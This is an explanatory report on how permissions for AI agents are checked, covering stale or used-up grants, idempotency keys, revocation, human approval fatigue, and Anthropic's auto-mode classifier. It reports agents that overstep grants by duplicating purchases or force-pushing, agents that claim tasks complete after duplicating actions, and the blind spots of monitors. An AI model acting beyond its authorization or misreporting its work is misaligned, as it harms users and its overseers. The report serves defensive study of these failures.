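A containment test examines one call at a time, but the harm may come from a combination of calls. ConLeash handles one version of this problem by labelling sensitive data as tainted. When the agent reads or copies a tainted file, the label follows the data to its destination. ConLeash also taints the output of any program the agent runs whose behaviour it can't predict. In the researchers' example, an agent compresses a sensitive file and tries to email the archive. An invariant blocks the email even though the archive has a new name and format.

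This works only if the user marked the original file as sensitive and the last step visibly sends data out. Suppose Dana lets the assistant share a folder with Alice, and a week later lets it reorganize files on her computer. The assistant moves Dana's cost calculations into the shared folder, where Alice can now read them. The move is a local write under ConLeash's location classes. To detect the disclosure, a check would need data showing that the folder is shared.

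*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes checking an action's cumulative consequence instead. Its system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, traces where the data in a pending action came from and works out what workflow the action would complete. When the researchers used it to block actions, unsafe effects fell sharply. In Dana's case, such a check would identify the move as giving Alice access to the cost calculations.

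Changes to the rules can cause a similar problem. Suppose Dana lets an agent send one message to Alice and one to Bob, then widens the first grant to cover either recipient. The list of permitted recipients stays the same, so a test that compares individual actions finds no expansion, but Bob can now receive two messages. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for rules that depend on earlier actions, reports a revision of this kind that passed a containment check on individual effects but still allowed a forbidden sequence.

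Some violations don't appear even in a complete record of one task. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose Dana is free on Tuesday and Thursday, and the assistant offers Tuesday if her Wednesday appointment is an ordinary meeting but Thursday if it is a confidential job interview. Both offers are true, so neither breaks a rule on its own. A reviewer would have to compare the two cases to see that the choice of day depends on why she is busy, which the assistant had no permission to disclose.

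Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this type. Every run is acceptable by itself, so flagging one would be a false alarm. Better models don't remove this limit. In an example the researchers constructed, nine language models approved almost every action when they saw the runs separately, but flagged the problem when they saw both together. Real agents also vary at random, so a difference between two runs may not indicate a violation, and a monitor would need many comparisons to be confident.

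Most combinations are easier to catch than this one. In 22 of 60 test runs, a live agent disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that took the combination into account eliminated the problem. The simplest remedy for the calendar is to have the tool return only free and busy times, so that the assistant's choice of day can't depend on the interview.

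## When a matching grant has expired, been used or been overtaken by events

An action can match the wording of a grant and still need a fresh decision. A containment test compares a call with that wording, and the wording of Dana's May grant is the same in June even if the deadline has passed, the message has been sent or Alice has changed jobs.

A grant authorizes an action only if all of the following hold when the action takes effect:

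- **Covered.** The action lies wholly within the grant's scope.
- **Unexpired.** The grant's time limit hasn't passed. A refreshed token can outlive the grant by months, so a valid token doesn't settle this.
- **Not used up.** Earlier actions, including unfinished ones, have left enough of any limit on number or amount.
- **Not revoked.** The person who gave the grant hasn't withdrawn it.
- **Conditions still true.** The facts that the grant depends on are still facts.

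An action takes effect when the shop accepts the order or the mail service sends the message. That may be hours after the assistant prepared the request and checked its permission.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gives a formal version of this test:

CTA(x, C) ≡ ∃J ∈ C. Valid(x, J)

Here x is the exact action together with the state of the world at that moment, C is the set of available justifications, and J is one of them. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", so a single justification has to pass every part of the test. Suppose Dana approves sending version 7 of a price list. The list changes to version 8, she approves that too, and then she withdraws the second approval. A host that checks separately for an approval in force and an approval of the current version will find the first in her approval of version 7 and the second in her withdrawn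 approval of version 8. It will then send version 8, which Dana had decided not to send.

### One chair, at most $200

On 1 June, Dana tells the assistant to buy one office chair for at most $200 by 30 June, and it buys one for $180. A $210 chair would fall outside the grant, and an order on 1 July would be too late. A second $180 chair ordered on 10 June would match the grant's wording, but Dana already has the one chair she asked for.

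Zhou and Zhang describe two ways that second purchase could happen. In one, the assistant passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one item. Each buys a chair for $180, so both stay within their own limits, but Dana ends up with two chairs and a $360 bill. In the other, a single agent places the order and the connection times out before the shop replies. If the order went through and the agent tries again, the result is the same.

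To prevent the first mistake, the agents need a shared record of what remains of Dana's permission. Before ordering, an agent reserves the item, and the record accepts the reservation only if

bought + reserved + requested ≤ limit

The system has to check how many uses of a grant remain and record a reservation in one indivisible step, called an atomic operation. Otherwise, two agents could both read "one left" before either had recorded a reservation.

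| Event | Bought | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dana gives the grant** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent A reserves the chair** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent B tries to reserve one and fails** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **A's order times out** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **The shop confirms the order** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the shop instead confirmed that it never received the order and never will, the chair would become available again. Until the shop answers, Zhou and Zhang would count the chair as possibly already bought. This can leave Dana without a chair for a while, but otherwise the agent would have to guess whether the order went through.

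A shared budget works the same way. If Dana had allowed $200 in total for several small items, each agent would have to reserve the most its order could cost, including delivery, and release whatever it didn't spend.

### Retrying without buying twice

A sensible agent would check its list of orders before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works with nine models and simulated services for billing, mail and other tasks. When the first request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six most capable models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the same models repeated the action in 56% of runs.

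Better checking can't fully solve this. If an order has disappeared, the agent can complete the task only by ordering again, but a slow order looks the same as a lost one until it arrives. So an agent that is sure to reorder when an order is lost will also reorder when one is slow, if the delay is long enough. Li proves this for any service that can't recognize repeats and has no known limit on delays. Where the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. Where delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour waiting rule improved the results, but only to 84%.

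A more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across every attempt at one operation. A service that supports these keys carries out the operation at most once and answers a repeat with the original result. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. None of the 432 retries that used a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

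Ordinary software usually repeats a failed request exactly, but an agent may rewrite it. Zhou and Zhang point out that after a timeout it may change the arguments, split the order or switch tools. This matters if the key depends on the request's content. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute theirs like this:

k = hash(agent, action type, content, time period)

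Suppose the assistant retries Dana's order and adds "leave at reception" to the delivery note. The new content changes the key, so the shop treats the retry as a new order. A retry by a different agent or in the next time period would also get a new key.

The host should therefore create one identifier for Dana's decision to buy a chair before the first attempt, and attach it to every later attempt. Li recommends something similar. The billing service in Li's tests, modelled on the payment company Stripe, rejects a request that reuses an identifier with different details. That check would stop the rewritten order for Dana's chair.

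Leaving the choice of key to the model is risky. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other models chose correctly every time.

A key also can't help if the assistant gives up on the first shop and orders from another, because the second shop has no record of it. Only the shared reservation would prevent the purchase of a second chair. Many services don't accept keys, and neither did Li's simulated mail tool. When a service doesn't, the safest course after an unclear failure is to stop and ask. When the capable models had no way to check, they usually turned to a human operator, and they repeated fewer actions (13%) than when they could check for themselves (about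 30%). Dana also can't rely on the assistant to notice a duplicate, since agents reported the task complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

### Approving one exact action

The chair grant leaves the shop and the price open. For a riskier action, a person can approve the finished request and nothing else. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a system that works this way. LeanGuard checks every tool call against rules written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify proofs about programs. When a rule requires the user's confirmation, the process runs as follows:

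1. The agent proposes a call, and the host takes a snapshot of the records that the permission depends on. The snapshot gets a revision code, which changes if any of those records change.
2. The host prepares a proposal that fixes the action, its arguments, the resource, the revision code and the details it will show the user.
3. The user confirms on a screen that the agent doesn't control.
4. The agent issues the call. If it differs from the proposal, or the revision code has changed, the host refuses it.
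5. Before running the tool, the host records a reservation. From then on nobody can use the confirmation again, whether or not the service has replied.
6. The host records success, failure or an unknown outcome. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place and the host doesn't retry automatically.

If Dana confirmed the June message to Bob under this system, her confirmation would apply to `prices-june` as it stood when she saw it. If a colleague corrected a price a minute later, the assistant would have to ask her again.

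One set of LeanGuard's rules also requires confirmation of a sensitive action to be at most ten minutes old. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, uses fifteen minutes for a similar approval. Neither number has any special justification, but a short limit gives some protection against changes that nobody thought to include in the snapshot.

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five models on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without LeanGuard and none with it. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9% with LeanGuard, a difference small enough to be chance. The calls it stopped included 338 changes that the customer hadn't confirmed.

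On a second benchmark, which tests resistance to attacks, the agents had permission only to read and no way to get approval for anything else. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but without a working approval step the strict check also blocked much of the legitimate work, and completion of legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

The proofs cover LeanGuard's decision procedure but not the step that turns a person's words into a record of consent. If Dana types "fine, but leave out the wholesale prices", that step has to register that she hasn't approved the message as it stands. In the customer-service tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect records.

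### A standing permission with a stale order

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose permission to trade depends on evidence that it performs well under certain market conditions. Each state of the agent's authority has a number, called an epoch. In epoch 41, the agent gets authorization for an order, but the market is severely disrupted while the order is still in a queue, waiting to be submitted. The earlier test results are still genuine, but they come from calmer markets and no longer apply. The system lowers the agent's trading limit and moves to epoch 42.

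The program that submits queued orders rejects this one because it carries epoch number 41. The agent may still trade within the lower limit, but the order needs a new authorization under epoch 42. The limit fell because the policy ties its size to evidence that no longer applies. Nobody has withdrawn the agent's standing permission or edited the policy.

An action can also become outdated while the agent's general authority stays the same, so Shajari proposes a second number for the facts behind a particular authorization. For example, if the assistant queues a message to Bob on Monday under Dana's monthly price-list rule, and Dana replaces the file on Tuesday, the queued message is out of date even though the rule hasn't changed.

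Shajari tested the design only with a simulated broker, and the program rejected stale orders before they reached the broker. The tests didn't cover a change that arrives between the final check and the trade. The system also has to observe a change before it can react, and a market disruption is easier to observe than most changes in Dana's office.

### Changed recipients, tools and tasks

The address `alice@partner.example` can stay the same while its reader changes. If Alice leaves and her company redirects her mail to Bob, a message to her address still matches the May grant exactly, even though Dana chose Alice as the recipient. In the UT Austin lecture, the program looks up the actual recipients again just before sending and compares them with the list the approver saw. This would catch an updated directory or a new member of a mailing list, but not forwarding inside Alice's company,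 which Dana's host can't see.

A tool can also change after someone approves its use. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw users could approve the command `sh ./script.sh`, and the approval still applied after someone rewrote the script, even though the same command now did something else. To prevent this, the approval has to include a fingerprint of the script's contents. In the other 12 cases, nothing had changed, but the product ran something other than what the person had approved, such as a command with arguments that the prompt hadn't displayed.

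A changed task is harder to detect because the change may not be recorded anywhere. Suppose Dana wanted the chair for a new colleague, who then turns down the job. She may forget that she gave the instruction, and the assistant will order a chair that nobody needs. If she had said whom the chair was for and the assistant could see the staff list, it could have checked first. Other changes are recorded. Shajari cites a case from OWASP, a software-security organization, in which a user lowers a spending limit but a purchase already under way continues under the old authorization. Zhou and Zhang note that delegated agents can also keep working after the agent that delegated to them has changed its plan. When Dana changes a task, the host should therefore cancel the permissions it granted for the old one.

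### What revocation can still stop

If Dana changes her mind about the chair, the effect depends on how far the order has gone.

| Stage | What revocation stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Before sending** | The order, if something checks the grant again before it leaves | Nothing to undo |
| **In progress, outcome unknown** | A retry | The original order, which may have gone through. Someone has to ask the shop, and cancel it if the shop allows that |
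| **After delivery** | Further purchases under the grant | The chair, which she may be able to return. If the action was an email, the recipient keeps the information |

Even in the first row, an agent that has already seen the approval may not check it again. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which the approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through, and instructed them to act only while both still held. When the change came without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authorization in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. In some of these runs, the models had no tool that could have revealed the change. When they received a notice, the counts fell to 1 and 0. With a tool for looking up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol's count fell to 2, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell only to 22.

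Notices help, but Dana might revoke the grant just after the assistant last checks it, so the service that carries out the action has to make the final check itself. This is difficult when one company keeps the approvals and another takes the orders. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval service issue a pass for one exact action, and that the other service use up the pass as it acts. The pass can remain valid after the grant is revoked, until it expires. If it lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the other service can accept it at most τ + 2ε seconds after issue. With a ten-second pass and accurate clocks, Dana's revocation could take about ten seconds to take effect. To make it immediate, the two services would have to coordinate on every action.

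Revoking one grant doesn't stop an action that another grant covers. If Dana cancels her approval of a message to Bob but leaves her monthly rule in place, the agent may still send him the list under that rule.

### Rechecking without constant interruptions

All this checking could make an agent tiresome to use. Files and calendars change all day, and if every change cancelled an approval, Dana would constantly have to renew her approvals. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, each of the five models proposed two changes to a support ticket at once, and a reviewer approved both when the ticket was at version 7. The first change created version 8, so the system refused the second, although nobody else had touched the ticket.

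Software can recheck a grant before every call and prompt Dana only when a check fails. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, approving an action, issuing the pass and using it typically took about 50 milliseconds in total.

Most failures should also be avoidable if the approval depends only on facts that matter to the decision. In a comparison by Santos-Grueiro, version counters that covered a whole service blocked nine harmless actions, and narrower checks allowed all nine. For the June message, the relevant facts are the contents of `prices-june` and Bob's address. A new file elsewhere in the folder shouldn't matter. A short list of facts may leave out something important, so a large payment should have a longer list than a routine email.

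As with the May instruction, one decision can cover several calls while its conditions hold, including a retry under the same identifier if the mail service recognizes repeats. Zhou and Zhang would also group related operations into one clearly limited request. The reviewer could then have approved both ticket changes as a sequence, with the second allowed only on the version that the first produces.

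The UT Austin lecture seems to reject this approach, because it says an approval should cover one exact effect and "never a goal". But it requires exact approval only for actions with serious consequences outside the system, such as sending email or publishing grades. The assistant can read files and make local changes that the user can undo without asking. Dana would therefore see one prompt for the June message, however many calls the assistant made to prepare it. If she isn't there to answer, the message waits, because the lecture doesn't allow a program to treat an approver's absence as consent.

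## How people and reviewing models decide when asked

When a host holds the June message for approval, the outcome depends on who answers. Dana might read the prompt and refuse, or she might click yes because she has been clicking yes all morning. The host could also send the question to a second model, or predict Dana's answer from her earlier ones.

### Reusing a first answer on Android

Smartphone makers faced a similar choice about ten years ago. Android used to list an app's permissions when the user installed it, and anyone who objected to one had to go without the app. Later versions followed the iPhone and asked when an app first tried to use something sensitive, such as the user's location or contacts. The phone then applied that answer to every later attempt by the same app. Researchers call this ask-on-first-use.

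An app's first attempt to use a permission may differ greatly from later ones. For example, someone who shares her location with an app to find a nearby restaurant also unintentionally lets the app use it for advertising.

Before Android changed its permission design, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones for a week, then showed them screenshots of what they had been doing when apps used sensitive permissions (*Android Permissions Remystified*, 2015). In one, the user was playing Solitaire while Spotify scanned for nearby wireless networks in the background. At least 80% of participants would have blocked at least one request, and participants wanted to block about a third of all requests. Their answers depended on whether they worried about that kind of data and whether they understood why the app needed it.

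The researchers drew on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that using personal information violates privacy when it goes against the expectations of the setting. Permission to use someone's location therefore depends on the circumstances in which they gave it.

*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), a larger study, tested ask-on-first-use, in which the phone reuses a user's first answer. It followed 131 Android users for an average of 32 days. Participants occasionally saw a prompt describing something an app had just done and answered whether they would have allowed it. They would have blocked 60% of these requests. Ask-on-first-use would have matched their answers 84% of the time. Many participants' answers varied with which app they were using and whether the requesting app was visible,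 but a saved yes doesn't include that information.

An error rate of 16% is high when apps request data all day, but asking every time isn't practical. The researchers estimate that leaving even 10% of the decisions to the user would mean a prompt every three minutes. They instead trained a program to predict each answer from the user's earlier decisions and the current circumstances, and to ask only when a prediction was uncertain. It matched users' answers at least 95% of the time.

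This result is hard to apply to agents for two reasons. Participants were judging something that had already happened, so refusing had no downside for them and didn't break the app. Also, a phone can detect whether an app is on the screen, but Dana's host may have no record of the difference between Alice and Bob that matters to her.

### Yan's comparison of three permission designs

Yan's experiment in August 2026 compared three ways of supervising an agent. Each of the 113 participants, all adults in the United States who didn't work in the software industry, supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finalized the travel plans. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach.

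| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How it worked** | Every action waited for the participant | A model let some actions run and passed the rest to the participant | The participant set "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action |
| **Participants** | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| **Average number of prompts** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Average time spent deciding** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |
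| **Share of overreach blocked** | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Rules that people wrote themselves blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action, after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They let through about 1.4 more overreach actions per person. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead under every design, so the better-protected groups weren't simply refusing everything.

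The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, but 23 people still chose "ask". That was reasonable, since they couldn't have known which actions would come up that day.

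Uncertainty about the future is only part of the explanation. People often didn't set a rule even when they had a firm view about specific examples. Before the task, Yan showed everyone two examples of each kind of action. In 22 cases, someone in the rules group answered "do it automatically" to both or "never" to both, but they set the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

The rules group faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules referred the other 199 to participants, who approved 133. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had therefore approved 133 when asked. In 56 cases, participants saw a prompt for an action a few minutes after answering "never" to the corresponding example. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

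Of the people who saw each prompt, this share approved:

| Overreach action | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call the airport to confirm the flight** | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| **Add $12 travel insurance** | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| **Permanently delete an old work timesheet** | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| **Read recent bank transactions** | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| **Post publicly that the user is travelling** | 21% | 30% | 48% |
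| **Buy a $25 airport lounge pass** | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| **Read private messages** | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column overstates the difference, because anyone who had set a "never" rule for an action didn't see the prompt. But the difference remains when everyone is counted. Of the 35 people with standing rules, 19 (54%) let the assistant read their private messages, either by approving it or through an "allow" rule, compared with 35% of the people who had to approve each action.

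An approval is a valid way to authorize something new, so a participant who decided she wanted the lounge pass and clicked yes gave the assistant the authority it had lacked. Yan's overreach figure counts actions outside the original request, including some the person may have wanted. But everyone read the same description of each action, so if the answers reflected only what people wanted, they should have been about the same in all three groups. The permission design seems to have influenced them. Someone who has written "ask me first" may take the prompt as a sign that the safeguard is working, and then examine the prompt less closely. That explanation is a guess, because the designs differed in several ways and Yan can't isolate the cause.

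The reviewing model in this experiment referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with three necessary ones, such as paying $35 for the airport ride. Participants then approved 46% of the overreach. When a reviewing model can only decide which questions reach the user, protection against overreach depends on how well the user answers them.

The study is limited because it took only about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or messages at risk. Yan also assigned people to the groups at random at first, but later recruited more people only for the rules group. These later recruits don't explain the gap between standing rules and approval of each action, which was 25.0 points among the 94 people from the original recruitment, though only 16 of those 94 had used rules. The evidence that standing rules blocked less overreach than automated review is weaker, because the 14.5-point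 difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save total time in the experiment, but they took effort only once and might save time over a longer period.

Participants reported a similar sense of control under all three designs, so a company that judges its permission prompts by asking customers whether they feel in control could miss a large difference in what the prompts stop.

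### What programmers approve in Claude Code

Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts. A programmer working with a coding agent may see hundreds in a day, so prompt fatigue has much more time to develop.

For this reason, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. In auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user being asked about each one. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that version 2.1.283 made it the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic presents its data for the decision in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

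Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. The approval rate can't establish this by itself, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Plans also differ from permission prompts, since people often reject a plan because they want a better approach rather than because it is dangerous.

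Users' rules and settings are more informative, because they show that many users had arranged not to see permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for Bash commands. Many of these rules allowed any command at all, or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

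To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because the original command ran instead. Anthropic also gave the dangerous commands to auto mode's classifier, the model that decides whether to block an action.

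| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This decline is the best evidence of fatigue in Anthropic's data, because everyone should have refused these commands.

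The testers had less reason to be careful than someone working on her own files, so 13.6% may underestimate ordinary users. The test also didn't include people told to look for danger, so it is weak evidence of how well a careful reviewer would do. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so judging the real classifier's 89% also requires knowing how often it blocks harmless work.

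Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it sells Claude Code. In the same announcement, it promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents running for hours and reports that business customers who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. The expected conclusion was also public before the data. Software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic employee Cat Wu, whom he interviewed at a conference the month before, as saying that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". This doesn't make the counts wrong, but an outside group should repeat the test.

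Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people who prefer manual approval may do riskier work. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so neither figure is the rate in ordinary use.

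### How the classifier looks for consent

A reviewing model has to judge both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user agreed to it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company's classifier does this.

The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The host removes everything else, including the agent's explanations and the results its tools return. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier that the user "implicitly approved" something, and keeps instructions planted in web pages from reaching the classifier. When Anthropic left this material in, the classifier did worse at catching agents that went too far. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

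Under the written criteria, what the user asked for is authorized, and whatever the agent chose on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. "Clean up old branches" doesn't authorize an agent to delete a batch of branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. If she says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the agent chose the job, which may belong to a colleague.

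Suppose Dana used a similar reviewer and told her assistant to send the list to Alice. The reviewer should block a call that sends it to Bob, because Dana never named him. The decision would be harder if she had asked the assistant to send it to "the partner's contact". Without access to the directory entry, the reviewer couldn't check whether the assistant had looked up Bob's address or invented it. Anthropic accepts this weakness in exchange for protection against planted instructions.

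An agent can also pass work to a second agent. To the second agent, the first agent's instruction looks like a message from the user, so every task would appear to have the user's consent. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote.

Auto mode keeps a user's standing allow rules if they are narrow, such as a rule for a program that formats code. It sets aside rules that would let the agent run any code, including those that allow every shell command or every Python program, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the review. The settings file doesn't change, and the broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

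This overrides something the user explicitly allowed, but someone who allowed all Python programs probably wanted to stop the prompts and hadn't considered every program an agent might write. She can still get the old behaviour by changing modes. Anthropic also has a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user requests them, such as sending secrets outside the organization. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

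### Why it misses real overreach

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast check that outputs yes or no with no explanation and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about the case before deciding. The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it reduces false alarms but also lets through a larger number of dangerous actions.

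Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases where an agent tried to do more than the user had authorized.

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Real overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast check alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly accepted something the user had said as consent for the action. For instance, a user had said "clean up the PR", which asks for improvements to a proposed code change, and the agent used a force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that one approval as a general permission. Anthropic calls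 this "approval-shaped evidence".

A person would make the same error by reading Dana's May instruction as covering Bob. The instruction and the approval are both real, both concern price lists, and the new action resembles the old one. Finding the relevant sentence is easier than comparing it with the full effect of the action, and the classifier sometimes stops before finishing that comparison. Anthropic reports that it tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

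The company describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who examine every action. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### An independent test with ambiguous instructions

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, their benchmark of 128 prompts covering four kinds of work in running and maintaining software systems. Each prompt makes the user's aim clear but leaves open which resources the agent may touch, how much the action may affect or how risky it may be. The researchers used an answer key to check 253 actions that changed something.

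Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Among the actions the classifier itself evaluated, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. A stricter setting would not have solved the problem, because the classifier was already blocking many acceptable actions.

| Test | What auto mode had to judge | Share missed |
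|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's comparison with paid testers** | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| **Anthropic's real cases** | Actions that went beyond what an employee had authorized | 17% |
| **AmPermBench** | Actions under deliberately ambiguous instructions | 81% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. Their prompts are deliberately harder than typical use, so auto mode is unlikely to miss four out of five dangerous actions in ordinary use. Their test also dates from April, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, changes to the classifier reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%.

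Still, the three results are consistent with Anthropic's explanation of its own misses. The classifier does well when the command itself reveals the danger and badly when the answer depends on how much an instruction covers. The ConLeash comparison, in which auto mode detected few departures from what users had approved, is also consistent with this. Dana's June message is one of the hard cases, because an email with a price list attached is not dangerous in itself.

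A better test keeps the action the same and changes only the permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) does this with 50 scenarios, each in four versions with different permissions. A reviewer that considers only the operation will give the same answer to all four versions and get some wrong.

### Predicting what the user would say

A reviewing model like Anthropic's bases its decision on what the user's words authorize. Another approach is to estimate how the user would answer if asked for permission, which Wu and colleagues tested for requests to share personal data.

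The researchers asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and excluded two for invalid responses. Each participant decided about 20 tasks in areas such as travel, health and finance, and could answer "always share", "share but ask me next time", "don't share but ask me next time" or "never share". In a quarter of the tasks, the assistant requested at least one piece of data it didn't need.

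Participants often shared too much, and 97% agreed at least once to share something unnecessary. They shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, but withheld it in 62.5% of cases when they recognized that it wasn't. Participants often misunderstood what the task required, and answering prompts more carefully would not correct that. They were more cautious about finance than entertainment, choosing "always share" for 22.2% of finance requests and 55.6% of entertainment requests.

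To predict these decisions, Wu and colleagues gave a language model each person's earlier choices and their age, education and attitudes to privacy. They added predictions from a recommendation program, which looks for people who made similar choices. The combined system was right 85.1% of the time, but it shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused.

People had agreed to share in 69% of the decisions in the test, so a program that always said yes would have been right 69% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the predictor. With no record of a person's earlier choices, the predictor was right only 66.9% of the time, but this rose to 77.7% once it had choices from one to four tasks.

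The researchers also tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers, because those are the ones that leave the assistant to decide alone in future. More than half of all answers in the study were "ask me next time", so the predictor's score leaves out the requests that people most wanted to decide for themselves. In Yan's study, too, people overwhelmingly preferred to decide case by case.

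Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system gave only confident answers, but these covered only 25.9% of the requests. It also did poorly for people whose choices varied a lot from one subject to another, and was right 49% of the time for one of them. These may be the people who think hardest about each request. The ten participants with the most varied choices within a subject all rated privacy as very important, and many shared ordinary financial details but refused to share account numbers.

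Predicting that Dana would let Bob have the list is also different in principle from having her permission. Under the Restatement's test, her own earlier choices might be enough for a routine matter, but the choices of people who resemble her would not. The system also learns from people's choices, so if they share too much, it learns to do the same.

A prediction could still help the assistant decide which questions to ask first, or suggest an answer that Dana can change. The assistant could also use it to skip questions about data that she always refuses to share, where a wrong guess would only inconvenience her.

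### Choosing who should decide

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for letting users control what agents may do. Twelve reduced users' effort, eleven stated their rules in a precise, formal way and twelve enforced them with the same result every time, but none did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it.

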